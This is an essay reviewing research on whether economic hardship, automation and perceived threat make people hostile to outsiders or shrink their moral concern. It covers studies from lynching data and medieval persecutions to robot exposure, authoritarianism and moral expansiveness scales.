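In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that white mobs in the American South had lynched more Black people when the economy was doing badly, such as when cotton prices were low. The usual explanation was that farmers were frustrated and could not hit back at the cotton market, so they attacked people who could not defend themselves.

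Cotton prices were largely beyond the farmers' control, but a yearly series for a whole region is weak evidence because it contains only a few dozen observations, and any two things that change steadily over the same decades will seem related. The spread of telephones, for example, would seem related to the decline in lynching. Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, repeated the earlier analyses and extended them through the Great Depression, when a link between hardship and lynching should have been easy to see. They found no robust evidence of one, and similar methods found no robust link between economic conditions and recent hate crimes. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime* lists several other reanalyses, going back to 1946, that found the original result fragile. It also cites a study of Germany in the early 1990s that found no relationship between economic conditions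 and crimes against foreigners.

The dispute continues. The economist Cornelius Christian (2014), in *Lynchings, Labour, and Cotton in the US South*, used records from ten southern states and again found more lynchings when cotton prices were low. He attributes them to competition, arguing that white workers used terror to drive away Black rivals when there was less work. Frustration and competition both predict violence in bad years, so we could not tell which was responsible even if the correlation with cotton prices were solid.

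### Cold summers and the persecution of Jews

Following many places at once gives far more information than a single series. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama followed 936 European cities that had Jewish communities at some time between 1100 and 1800. They collected 1,366 persecutions from the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, of which 821 were expulsions and 545 were pogroms or other major attacks. They took temperatures for April to September, when cold weather damaged the harvest, from a reconstruction based on tree rings, pollen, ice cores and old documents.

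Leaving out some control variables, their main model is:

probability of persecution = β × (average temperature in the previous five years) + city effect + period effect

The city effect controls for anything permanent about a city, such as a long local tradition of antisemitism, and the period effect controls for anything that happened across Europe at the same time. Anderson and colleagues also treated the years around the Black Death separately, because mobs blamed Jews for the plague. The coefficient β then measures whether a city was more likely to persecute Jews after summers that were unusually cold for that city and that time.

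Their estimate of β was −3.19 percentage points per degree Celsius. Temperatures typically varied by about a third of a degree, so an ordinary cold spell raised the risk of persecution over the next five years by about one percentage point, nearly half the average risk of 2.2%. Later temperatures did not predict earlier persecutions, as we would expect if cold weather contributed to them. But about half of the estimate depends on the mass expulsions ordered by the monarchies of Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497. Without them, it shrinks to −1.60.

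The famine of the early fourteenth century shows how bad harvests could lead to massacres. In 1315 Jews received permission to resettle in France if they served the crown as moneylenders and fiscal agents. Several disastrous harvests followed. In 1320 a peasant movement known as the Pastoureaux, or shepherds, attacked royal castles in the north, then moved south and attacked Jews in Toulouse, Albi and many other towns. The king protected Jews where he could, but the attackers massacred them where royal authority was weak.

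Famine did not make the Jews of Toulouse more dangerous, so the attacks on them fit Inglehart and Welzel's idea that any insecurity makes people less tolerant better than Buchanan and Powell's focus on threats from outsiders. However, many Jews were creditors, and debts are harder to repay after a failed harvest. Some people at the time claimed that debtors had incited the Pastoureaux. The attackers may therefore have felt exploited, or seen a chance to escape their debts.

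Anderson and colleagues do not claim that cold weather created antisemitism, which was already widespread. They also cite a study by the economist Emily Oster linking cold weather to witch trials in early modern Europe, and one by Edward Miguel linking extreme rainfall to the killing of supposed witches in Tanzania. People usually accuse neighbours or relatives of witchcraft, so hardship can also turn a community against its own members.

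More than half of the persecutions were expulsions, which people in authority ordered. Rulers normally had reason to protect Jews, whose taxes were valuable. But a ruler with little other revenue might seize their property when harvests failed, or give them up to appease a rebellious population. As this account predicts, cold weather had its strongest effect in weak states. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the work, the researchers report that the weather had no discernible effect on expulsions after 1600. They attribute the long decline in persecution partly to stronger states and better-connected markets.

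### Why banking crises differ from ordinary recessions

Modern voters seldom starve after a bad harvest, but they can lose their savings in a financial crisis. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections and 103 financial crises in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. Its data on the far right begin in 1919 because the available sources were not good enough to classify earlier parties.

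The far right's average share of the vote rose from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after. After accounting for economic growth and inflation, Funke and colleagues estimated a rise of about 30%, which would take a party from 6% to just under 8%. The far left made no comparable gain. The pattern also appeared outside the 1930s and the years after 2008. In Norway, for example, the Progress Party's vote share rose from 3.7% in 1985 to 13% in 1989, after a banking crisis in 1987.

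Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on support for the far right, and even severe slumps without a banking crash had a much weaker effect than banking crises did. This suggests that lost income alone is not enough to turn voters towards the far right. One possible reason for the difference is that people see a banking crisis as somebody's fault, especially if the government rescues the banks, but this cannot be confirmed from the election results.

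Funke and colleagues note that their comparisons may not show cause and effect. A far-right vote is also an imperfect measure of hostility to outsiders, because they count right-wing populist parties as far right and these parties attract people for several reasons. The Norwegian Progress Party, for instance, began as a protest against taxes.

### Competition from China

Chinese imports grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s and hurt some places much more than others. A town that made furniture might lose thousands of jobs, while a town full of insurance offices would only see furniture get cheaper. But the furniture factory may also have lost jobs because it was badly run. Economists try to separate the two causes by using China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries, which reflect China's growing strength rather than one town's failings.

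Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used the part of the import shock driven by changes in China to study American elections from 2000 to 2016. Exposed districts became more likely to elect a conservative Republican if they had a white majority, and a liberal Democrat if minorities were the majority. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of district, and exposed counties moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Autor and colleagues describe their evidence of realignment as "strong though not definitive".

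The same kind of shock therefore had different political effects depending on who lived in a district. This makes more sense if people under strain turn to the politicians who already claim to speak for their group. It is hard to explain as a simple reflex against outsiders, because electing a liberal Democrat is not a way to exclude them.

Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, found a similar pattern in Britain. Support for leaving the European Union was higher in regions that Chinese imports had hit harder, but it was unrelated to how many immigrants lived in a region or had recently arrived. Attitudes to immigration were also more closely related to the import shock than to actual immigration. Many voters hurt by Chinese competition seem to have blamed immigrants. Colantone and Stanig attribute the Leave vote to the lack of effective compensation for those who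 lost from globalisation, which suggests that governments could have softened the reaction.

*Not so far east* later replicated this result and found that imports from Central and Eastern Europe seemed to have an even larger effect. The paper treats this as some evidence that voters distinguish between sources of competition, perhaps because of press coverage or migration from the same region. If so, voters weren't blaming outsiders indiscriminately.

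### Blaming immigrants for what machines do

Robots are a useful test because they replace workers without belonging to any outgroup. If people who lose their jobs to robots still turn against foreigners, competition from foreigners cannot fully explain their hostility.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after controls for nativism, cultural traditionalism, concern about status and exposure to globalisation. They estimated each person's exposure from the occupations someone like them would probably have had before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. Current jobs would have been misleading, because a man whom robots pushed out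 of a car plant may now drive a taxi.

Since the link survived the control for nativism, some of these voters may have wanted to punish the government rather than exclude foreigners. An earlier version of the research, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that exposure to robots also made people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. But if robots made people more nativist, controlling for nativism would hide part of the robots' effect on hostility.

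Other research measures attitudes to immigrants more directly. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found that American workers at greater risk of automation were more likely to favour restrictions on immigration. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants in total. Seven used existing surveys from the United States and Europe and found that people who worried more about automation also viewed immigrants more negatively. According to the Association for Psychological Science, this held after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work abroad.

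In one experiment, participants decided which employees to lay off. Some learned that the company was automating, others that it was restructuring. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the automation group laid off a larger percentage of immigrants. This is better evidence of cause than the surveys because it comes from an experiment, and it measured a choice about people's jobs, though a hypothetical one.

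Joshua Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* Across six studies with 3,312 participants, they found that drawing attention to robot workers could reduce prejudice. They argue that differences of race or religion seem smaller when people compare themselves with machines, and call the resulting sense of shared humanity "panhumanism". For example, a factory worker might stop seeing an immigrant colleague as a rival if robots could replace them both.

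The difference may come from how people picture automation. According to a summary by IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, Jackson and his colleagues think prejudice grows when companies gradually stop replacing staff who leave, because workers then compete for fewer jobs without seeing a clear cause. They expect solidarity to be more likely when robots visibly replace humans. This is plausible, but reminding people of robots for a few minutes is not much like living through years of unemployment.

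Telling people about automation may make them neither more nor less hostile to outsiders. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which participants learned that automation was a greater risk to jobs than immigration or trade. Their views on immigration and trade did not change. Better information about why jobs are lost is evidently not always enough to stop people from blaming foreigners.

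### Early evidence on AI

Industrial robots mostly replaced manual workers, whereas AI can also do the work of translators, accountants and programmers. Early studies disagree about whether it has the same political effects. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used survey data from 26 European countries and measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with what AI patents describe. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines survey data with experiments in Western Europe, found that exposed people were less likely to support the populist right or the left, and more likely to support the mainstream right. They were also less supportive of redistribution.

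A lawyer who can handle twice as many cases with AI and a translator who loses most clients to it would both count as highly "exposed." The first study also used survey rounds from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when few respondents would have used such a system at work. We can learn little from either result about how people would react if AI replaced them in large numbers.

In 2026, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs published experiments on trust in democracy rather than hostility to outsiders. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that people in the United States and Britain trusted democratic institutions less after being told that AI replaces jobs. Lower trust could weaken ordinary people's power, because they may stop using the institutions through which they can pressure an elite.

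### Changed minds or changed votes?

A party hostile to immigrants can increase its share of the vote without anyone becoming more hostile. Suppose 100 people in a town always vote for such a party and 700 vote for others, giving it 12.5% of the vote. If 300 of those 700 lose faith in politics and stay at home, its share rises to 20%. Funke and colleagues controlled for turnout in each election and got much the same results. Lower turnout therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern after banking crises, but overall turnout figures don't show which people stayed at home.

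Votes also depend on what parties offer. According to PsyPost, Piero Stanig suspects that economic distress has favoured the right partly because labour unions have declined. In later work, Anelli and his co-authors found that union membership fell in European regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Laid-off workers may now hear about their troubles from nationalist politicians instead of union officials.

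Economist Edward Glaeser's *The Political Economy of Hatred* (2004) models why politicians spread hatred. In his model, they tell stories about an outgroup's crimes when this discredits opponents whose policies would benefit that group. Politicians who oppose redistribution therefore stir up hatred of poor minorities, while egalitarians stir up hatred of rich ones. Repetition makes the stories effective whether or not they are true, and people have little reason to check them unless a mistake would hurt them. Hardship might make voters more willing to listen, but in this model the hatred comes from politicians who benefit from spreading it.

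### People under strain and people in charge

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who had lost income or feared losing it. An AI-empowered elite would gain from the shock, since it would own the machines. Italo Colantone takes some comfort in how well companies that adopt robots tend to do. He told Bocconi University that they produce resources that could "in principle" pay for redistribution. But studies of people who lose from automation can't show whether those who gain from it would agree to share.

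Medieval rulers are the closest these studies come to an elite. The stronger ones protected Jews more reliably, but they were also protecting taxpayers, so this may not show that security makes the powerful more tolerant. A population whose work had been taken over by machines would have no taxes to offer. An elite that wanted to avoid redistribution would also have the motive Glaeser describes for spreading hatred of the poor. It could do this while feeling perfectly safe, and the people most receptive to its stories might be others who had lost their jobs to the same machines.

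## Does threat change everyone, or mainly people disposed to authoritarianism?

Chinese imports moved American districts in different political directions depending on who lived there. Within a district, too, the same threat may change some people's minds and not others'. Political psychologists disagree about which people react. The dispute matters here because safety can widen moral concern only in people who respond to it.

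### Obedience or independence

An authoritarian predisposition is a lasting preference for uniformity and group authority over difference and individual autonomy. People have it to varying degrees, and someone can have it without supporting a dictator. *Threat and Authoritarianism* (Hetherington and Weiler, 2012) describes how researchers first treated authoritarianism as a fixed personality and later as a disposition that people express only in certain situations.

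Researchers measure this disposition by asking which qualities matter more in a child, such as independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners. They don't ask about intolerance, because they want to test whether the disposition leads to it. Someone who chooses obedience and good behaviour every time gets the highest score. Stevens and Banducci (2022), in *What Are You Afraid of?*, found that British people's answers were fairly stable. Across three surveys over about a year, the average barely changed, and individuals' scores in any two surveys correlated at about 0.75.

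The questions aren't about politics, but threat may still affect the answers. A mother in a dangerous neighbourhood might value obedience because a child who wanders off could get hurt.

Pacific Standard's *Authoritarianism* reports an analysis by Karen Stenner and Jonathan Haidt in which about a third of white respondents in 29 liberal democracies were authoritarian "to some degree". That share depends on the cutoff for counting someone as authoritarian.

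### Two opposite predictions

Much early research on threat and authoritarianism compared whole societies or periods, but Feldman and Stenner (1997) compared individuals in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism*. In their theory, people disposed to authoritarianism desire social cohesion, and this desire affects their politics mainly when they perceive a "normative threat", such as untrustworthy leaders, open rule-breaking or visible disagreement about values. They then become less tolerant, while other people stay the same or become more tolerant. For example, if a town council quarrels in public over a new mosque, an authoritarian resident may start demanding that newcomers conform, while a less authoritarian neighbour may put up a welcome sign.

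Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, found almost the reverse in two national surveys after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Authoritarian Americans tended to favour aggressive policies and limits on civil liberties whether or not they felt threatened by terrorism. Less authoritarian Americans moved towards these positions when they felt threatened.

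The table shows the two patterns with invented numbers. Suppose half the people in a town are more authoritarian than the other half, and we score everyone's support for restricting outsiders' rights from 0 to 100.

| | Calm | Under threat, on Feldman and Stenner's account | Under threat, on Hetherington and Suhay's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| More authoritarian half | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Less authoritarian half | 30 | 25 | 50 |
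| Town average | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Gap between the halves | 30 | 60 | 10 |

The average rises by 10 points either way, so a poll that reported only averages could not tell the two accounts apart. Researchers therefore estimate how the gap changes:

support = a + b × A + c × T + d × (A × T)

Here A is 1 for the more authoritarian half and 0 for the others, and T is 1 under threat and 0 in calm times. The interaction, d, is how much threat changes the gap between the two groups. It is +30 on Feldman and Stenner's account and −20 on Hetherington and Suhay's. A negative d can also be an artefact of the questions, because someone who already gives the most restrictive answer to everything can't give a more restrictive one under threat.

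### A bombing during an election

On 22 May 2017, during a British general election campaign, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The British Election Study was interviewing a different random sample of about a thousand people each day, so Stevens and Banducci could compare answers from before and after the attack. About 4,000 respondents had already answered the child-rearing questions. The share of people who named terrorism or a related issue as the country's most important problem rose from 12% to 33%.

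Stevens and Banducci found both patterns. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most conservative. When asked whether they felt British rather than European, the least authoritarian people scored 0.50 if they perceived little terrorist threat and 0.60 if they perceived a lot. The most authoritarian scored 0.67 and 0.68 respectively. Their scores were well below 1, so the scale's upper limit doesn't explain why they differed so little.

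Normative threat had the opposite association. The most authoritarian people scored 0.74 on the same question when normative threat was high and 0.61 when it was low, while the least authoritarian scored 0.51 when it was high and 0.56 when it was low. The bombing itself, through both kinds of threat, had a much smaller estimated effect. It strengthened British identity by about 2 points out of 100 among the least authoritarian and by less than 1 point among the most authoritarian.

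Both measures of threat have weaknesses. Stevens and Banducci counted answers such as "we need to close the borders" as concern about terrorism, and people who say this will want stricter control of immigration. They measured normative threat by how far people placed themselves from the main parties and leaders on a left-right scale. Someone who puts Labour at 3 and the Conservatives at 8 has an average distance of 2.5 if she places herself at 5, but 4.5 if she places herself at 1 or 10. A high score may therefore just mean that someone has extreme views. If authoritarian extremists are mostly on the right and other extremists mostly on the left, the two groups will diverge even without any threat. This objection is less serious because Stevens and Banducci got similar results with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy.

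They suggest that authoritarian Americans changed so little after 2001 because their political leaders united. Republicans and Democrats sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the Capitol, and trust in government rose sharply. After the Manchester attack, the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn linked it to British foreign policy and cuts to police funding, and newspapers condemned him for his past associations with the Irish Republican Army. If this is right, an attack alarms authoritarian people most when it divides their leaders. The explanation is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a contrast between two countries.

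If both patterns are real, safety has a mixed effect on inclusion. Less authoritarian people are more tolerant when they feel physically safe, as the luxury-good hypothesis implies. But authoritarian people react to disagreement and difference, and an inclusive society usually has a lot of both. Greater safety could therefore help a society become more inclusive, which could then provoke a sizeable minority of its members. Stenner and Haidt think this has already happened, writing that Western liberal democracies "have now exceeded many people's capacity to tolerate them" (quoted in Pacific Standard).

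### A dangerous world or a competitive one

The psychologist John Duckitt proposed a dual-process model in 2001, in which prejudice has two sources. People who believe that the world is dangerous want order and conformity, which makes them more authoritarian. People who believe that the world is a competitive jungle, in which the strong win and the weak lose, come to prefer hierarchy between groups, a preference called social dominance orientation. Someone can hold either belief without the other. For example, a fund manager might feel safe but believe that people are poor because they lost the competition.

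Duckitt's model also predicts that the two kinds of people will dislike different groups. Authoritarian people should be hostile to those who seem dangerous or deviant, whereas people who prefer hierarchy should look down on those with low status, such as the unemployed, and resent groups that challenge their own position. *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020) cites research that fits part of this model. Threats to society as a whole go with more authoritarianism, and competitive environments go with a stronger preference for hierarchy.

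The preference for hierarchy may matter more for how elites treat the people below them, because elites can hold the poor in contempt without fearing them. Guards and walls give elites less reason to think the world is dangerous, but don't stop them from seeing life as a contest. People who gained power by beating rivals may find that view natural, and it is attractive because it implies that they deserve what they have.

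Authoritarian people sometimes support helping the poor. Arikan and Sekercioglu found that people in Europe with stronger authoritarian predispositions more strongly supported government responsibility for health care, pensions and unemployment benefits. An authoritarian ruler might feed the poor while demanding their obedience.

Psychologists have mostly studied students and the general public, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to real elites. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who likes being on top has a motive to describe life as a contest. Individual differences also matter more when only a few people make the decisions. Among millions of voters, the ruthless and the kind may roughly balance out, but a ruling group of a dozen could easily consist mostly of one or the other.

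### Many threats in many countries

Most research on threat and politics comes from the United States and Western Europe, but Brandt and colleagues used the World Values Survey to study 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. They tested whether six kinds of threat, including violence, poverty, neighbourhood crime and government surveillance, were associated with five kinds of political belief. Of the 30 associations, six linked threat to right-wing beliefs, nine linked it to left-wing beliefs, and 15 were not statistically significant. We would expect mostly right-wing associations if threat generally pushed people to the right.

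One of their measures, which asks whether natives should get scarce jobs before immigrants and men before women, comes close to measuring exclusion. People who worried about war or terrorism, or who had gone without food, medicine or income, were more likely to agree. People who worried about losing their jobs were not more likely to agree, which fits poorly with the idea that workers mainly want to shut out competitors.

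The results also varied between countries. People who worried more about violence placed themselves further to the right in the United States but further to the left in Kazakhstan. Brandt and colleagues tested whether 26 characteristics of countries, such as inequality or the quality of government, could explain such differences. Only 45 of 780 tests were statistically significant. They think people adopt whatever beliefs seem likely to deal with the threat they face, which would explain why hungry people want more redistribution.

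Their data came from a single round of surveys, so they could not observe anyone changing. In *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, Cassario and Brandt (2024) followed 11,189 Dutch people through up to 14 rounds of a survey between 2007 and 2023. They checked whether people's views on 11 topics changed with the national rates of unemployment, homicide and immigration, or with the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the 44 possible shifts, 21 were conservative, 9 were liberal and 14 were not significant. The average shift was less than 1% of the scale. In a second study, Americans in states with more violent crime, unemployment or racial diversity were not clearly more conservative.

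The Dutch panel covers many people but few levels of threat, because everyone in the country faced the same national rates in any given year. With at most 14 values for each threat, even the significant shifts could reflect other events in those years. A national homicide rate is also a poor measure of how safe any one person feels.

Cassario and Brandt tested whether people's responses varied with two general personality traits, openness to experience and conscientiousness, and found few consistent differences. They did not test authoritarianism, so authoritarian people could still have reacted more strongly than the small average effects they found. Deason (2022), in *Authoritarianism and perceived threat from the novel coronavirus*, cites research in which the pandemic brought out nationalism and prejudice in authoritarian people.

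A newer study, *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), seems to contradict these weak results. It analysed answers from 84,677 people. According to PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected*, people who felt more threatened were more supportive of authoritarian government, especially if conservative. But authoritarianism here means support for a strongman, military rule or rule by experts without public input, and a frightened person might want a strong leader to protect minorities as well as everyone else.

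### Strict and loose societies

Whole societies may also respond to threat. In 2011, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues compared 33 nations and distinguished "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and punish people who break them, from "loose" ones, which tolerate more deviance. Nations with a history of dense population, war, disease or natural disasters tended to be tighter. Gelfand thinks this is because people need to coordinate to survive such dangers. If a village depends on a dyke, for instance, a farmer who skips his turn to repair it could let the whole village flood.

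In 2019 Joshua Jackson, Gelfand and others extended this idea to prejudice against outsiders. They found more prejudice based on skin colour, religion, nationality and sexuality in nations, American states and pre-industrial societies with stricter norms. Strict norms also helped explain the link between past threats and prejudice. The results held after they controlled for economic development, inequality and shared cultural heritage. The control for shared heritage partly answers Galton's objection that related societies are not separate evidence.

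Outsiders don't cause floods and earthquakes, so this theory is closer to Inglehart and Welzel's existential security than to the idea of an alarm about hostile groups. In Jackson's account, outsiders suffer because they may not know or follow the rules. Gay people can suffer for a similar reason, even though they belong to the society. Buchanan and Powell's "social parasites", who disrupt a group's norms, would suffer in the same way.

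As with disease, a pattern between societies need not hold between the people in them. Brandt and colleagues point out that culturally right-wing countries also tend to be economically right-wing, but within many countries, culturally right-wing people are more likely to be economically left-wing. They also found that cultural tightness did not significantly change the link between personal threat and political beliefs. But they had data on tightness for only 19 countries, and they did not test whether threatened societies become tight.

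If threatened societies become stricter, they probably also teach their children to obey. People's answers to the child-rearing questions would then partly reflect dangers their parents or grandparents faced, and what looks like an individual predisposition would be a slow response to threat.

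## Does threat shrink moral concern itself?

Most of the research described so far measured prejudice, votes or authoritarian attitudes, whereas Buchanan and Powell's theory is about whether people think outsiders' interests count. People can dislike outsiders and still care about their interests, as when a man who finds the tourists in his town insufferable jumps into the harbour to save one from drowning. People can also neglect outsiders they don't dislike, as Buchanan and Powell's point about favouritism implies.

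Evidence that threat makes people dislike outsiders therefore doesn't show that threat makes them stop caring what happens to outsiders. Very few researchers have directly tested whether it does.

### Thirty entities and four zones

The best-known measure of moral concern is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Moral expansiveness*. Respondents place each of 30 entities in one of four zones on a diagram of concentric circles. An entity in the inner circle scores 3, which means the respondent feels obliged to ensure its welfare. The outer circle scores 2 and means moderate concern, while the fringes score 1 and carry no obligation. An entity outside the boundary scores 0, because the respondent thinks concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical". Total scores range from 0 to 90.

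There are three entities from each of ten categories, which include family and friends, the respondent's own group, outgroups, stigmatised people, villains, animals and plants. In the first study, 117 Americans scored 44 on average. They ranked family and friends first, then their own group, with outgroups lower and villains below plants. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) reports a similar order among Chinese participants, with family at the centre and murderers outside.

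Scores on the scale are somewhat related to what people do. In another of the studies, 89 Australian psychology students had the chance to write in support of legal rights for a captive chimpanzee called Tommy, for no extra course credit. Each additional point on the scale was associated with about 6% higher odds of writing, after controlling for empathy and several other traits. Scores also predicted whether people said they would give a kidney to a stranger or die to save others, though these choices were hypothetical.

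A total score can hide a loss of concern for outgroups, the change that matters most for the theory. Suppose Carla places every human entity except the villains in her inner circle and leaves animals, plants and the environment outside. That gives her 15 entities at 3 points each, for a total of 45. David gives full marks to his family, his own group and people he reveres, but nothing to outgroups, stigmatised people or villains, which makes 27. He gives another 18 points to animals, plants and the environment, so he also scores 45. If a war changed Carla's ratings to match David's, her total would stay the same.

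Some researchers instead use allocation tasks, in which people divide money or other goods between their own group and another. Others give people a chance to help strangers by giving up something of their own. People can't appear generous in these studies just by saying they are. But someone may share ten euros to look fair, and the stakes are usually too small to show what he would do if he had much more to lose.

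### Are moral circles larger in rich and safe countries?

Crimston and colleagues suggested that people whose basic needs are met can attend to more distant beings, so moral expansiveness scores might rise with national income. This is close to the luxury-good hypothesis. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) tested the suggestion in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, using answers from 6,665 participants recruited through 41 universities. The number of countries is 36 in the paper's full title but 39 in its method section.

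Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. National income, general prosperity, democracy and the homicide rate had no statistically significant relationship with moral expansiveness. The nonsignificant estimates for income, prosperity and homicide were the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, with slightly lower scores in richer countries and slightly higher scores in countries with higher homicide rates.

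So the study doesn't support the luxury-good hypothesis, but it is not a strong test of it. The participants were about 22 on average, and university students in a poor or violent country are often among its more sheltered people. Richer countries were overrepresented. They also tend to be democratic and have little crime, which makes it hard to separate the effects of wealth, democracy and crime with only 41 samples. The analysis also used total scores, which don't distinguish Carla from David.

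One result fits Buchanan and Powell's account better. People who trusted others more than their compatriots did had slightly larger moral circles, and trusting strangers is close to not feeling threatened by them. People who saw a wider gap between rich and poor had slightly smaller circles. Each one-unit difference in trust or perceived inequality went with a difference of less than one point on the 90-point scale. Kirkland and colleagues also acknowledge that caring about more beings might make people more trusting. Countries with higher average trust did not have higher average scores.

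A larger survey also found little sign that wealth widens the moral circle. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries, using a different measure of the moral circle. The circle's size was unrelated to national disposable income and almost unrelated to where people placed themselves on their society's economic ladder. Again, only about 4% of the variation in size was between countries. People who felt worse off said they would give slightly *more* of a hypothetical day's income to charity.

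The circles in this survey were slightly larger in more unequal countries, but the link was no longer significant among the 28 samples that were representative of their countries by age and gender. The researchers collected the data during the COVID-19 pandemic, when even people in rich countries had reason to feel unsafe.

I think these surveys count against the idea that prosperity by itself makes individuals care about more beings. They don't contradict Inglehart and Welzel's finding that people in secure societies express more tolerant values, since tolerating a gay neighbour is easier than feeling responsible for his welfare. They also don't rule out an effect on institutions. Dutch and Nigerian students could feel equally concerned about people with severe disabilities while the Dutch state paid for far more of their care. If prosperity works this way, it helps people pay for care they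 already want to provide, and a rich elite without that concern would have no reason to spend the money.

### What experiments have tested

To find out what threat does, researchers would have to create it and then measure whether participants still give weight to outsiders' interests, and few have done so. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* (2023) notes that researchers have studied stable differences in moral expansiveness between people and societies more than situations that might change it.

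The limited evidence suggests that people's answers about the moral circle change easily. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, a review by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), describes experiments by the psychologist Simon Laham in which people who decided whom to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who decided whom to include. In another, people who had to think of 15 members reported smaller circles than people who had to think of three. A small drop in scores after a frightening news story would be hard to interpret because a change of wording can also affect scores.

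People also adjust their moral concern to suit their own interests. Meat-eaters, for example, attribute less moral value to a cow when they are about to eat beef, even though the cow is no more of a threat. The review also cites Susan Opotow's work on how people deny moral standing to animals whose needs conflict with their own.

In the studies in the review that come closest to manipulating threat, researchers remind people that they will die. These reminders have led participants to exclude members of other groups. But in 2022 Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiment, failed to reproduce a classic effect of such reminders. The effect was on how Americans judged someone who criticised their country, so the failure is only indirect evidence about moral concern.

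Scarcity has had more attention, with mixed results. In *Ingroup favoritism overrides fairness when resources are limited*, participants accepted or rejected computer-generated divisions of a resource (time rather than money). They were more willing to accept unfair divisions that favoured their own group when the resource was scarcer. According to the paper, earlier experiments contradict one another, presumably because they defined scarcity differently.

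*When resources run short* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who experienced scarcity spent less of their own allowance punishing someone who had treated another person unfairly. The effect was still present two months later, unusually long for this kind of research. But the victims were not members of a threatening group. Scarcity seems to have made people less willing to pay to defend a stranger, though they may still have thought the stranger had been wronged.

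Other experiments do create a threat from outsiders but don't measure moral concern directly. In *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice* (2021), 321 Americans read about fictional "Sandirian" immigrants taking jobs in a small town, in versions meant to make the immigrants seem more or less of a moral threat. They then judged how justified a resident would be in posting hate speech or shouting slurs. Approving of such acts is closer to moral exclusion than dislike is, but a participant could condemn them and still not care if the immigrants went hungry.

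There is therefore no substantial set of replicated experiments showing that a threat from outsiders makes people deny those outsiders moral standing. A good experiment would measure concern for each category separately, because in a combined score a rise in concern for dogs could offset a drop in concern for outgroups. It would also retest the same people months later.

### Helping your own group without hurting the other

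Threat might also increase loyalty to one's own group without reducing concern for anyone else. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer traces the opposite view to William Graham Sumner, who in 1906 described loyalty within groups and hostility between them as "common products of the same situation", which was conflict over scarce resources. A soldier's behaviour can't show which view is right, because the same shot may protect his comrades and kill an enemy.

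Early laboratory games had the same ambiguity. In one, players in two groups could contribute to a fund that helped their own group and harmed the other. Someone who contributed might have wanted either result. In 2008 the psychologists Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a second fund, which helped the player's own group just as much but had no effect on the other group.

Weisel and Böhm (2015) used this game and a new version of it in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. Each player belonged to a group of three that faced another group of three, and could keep €40 or contribute it. The table shows how one player's choice affects everyone. Apart from the €40, the amounts in it are illustrative but fit the game's structure.

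| Choice | Player ends up with | Each of two team-mates | Each of three opponents, original game | Each of three opponents, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | €40 | no change | no change | no change |
| Give to the fund for own group only | €20 | +€20 | no change | no change |
| Give to the fund that affects both groups | €20 | +€20 | −€20 | +€20 |

A selfish player keeps the money. Giving it up leaves her €20 worse off but makes her group €20 better off overall, because its three members receive €60 between them. Both funds cost her the same and help her team-mates equally, so her choice between them shows what she wants for the opponents. The original game lets her harm them or leave them alone, while the new version lets her help them at no extra cost or refuse to.

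When players in an experiment by Halevy and his colleagues could help their own group only through a fund that also harmed the other group, they put about 30% of their money into it. When they could help without harming, they put only about 6% into the harmful fund, so most of the 30% had been meant to help their own group rather than hurt the other. A later experiment got similar results even after forcing groups through several rounds of conflict.

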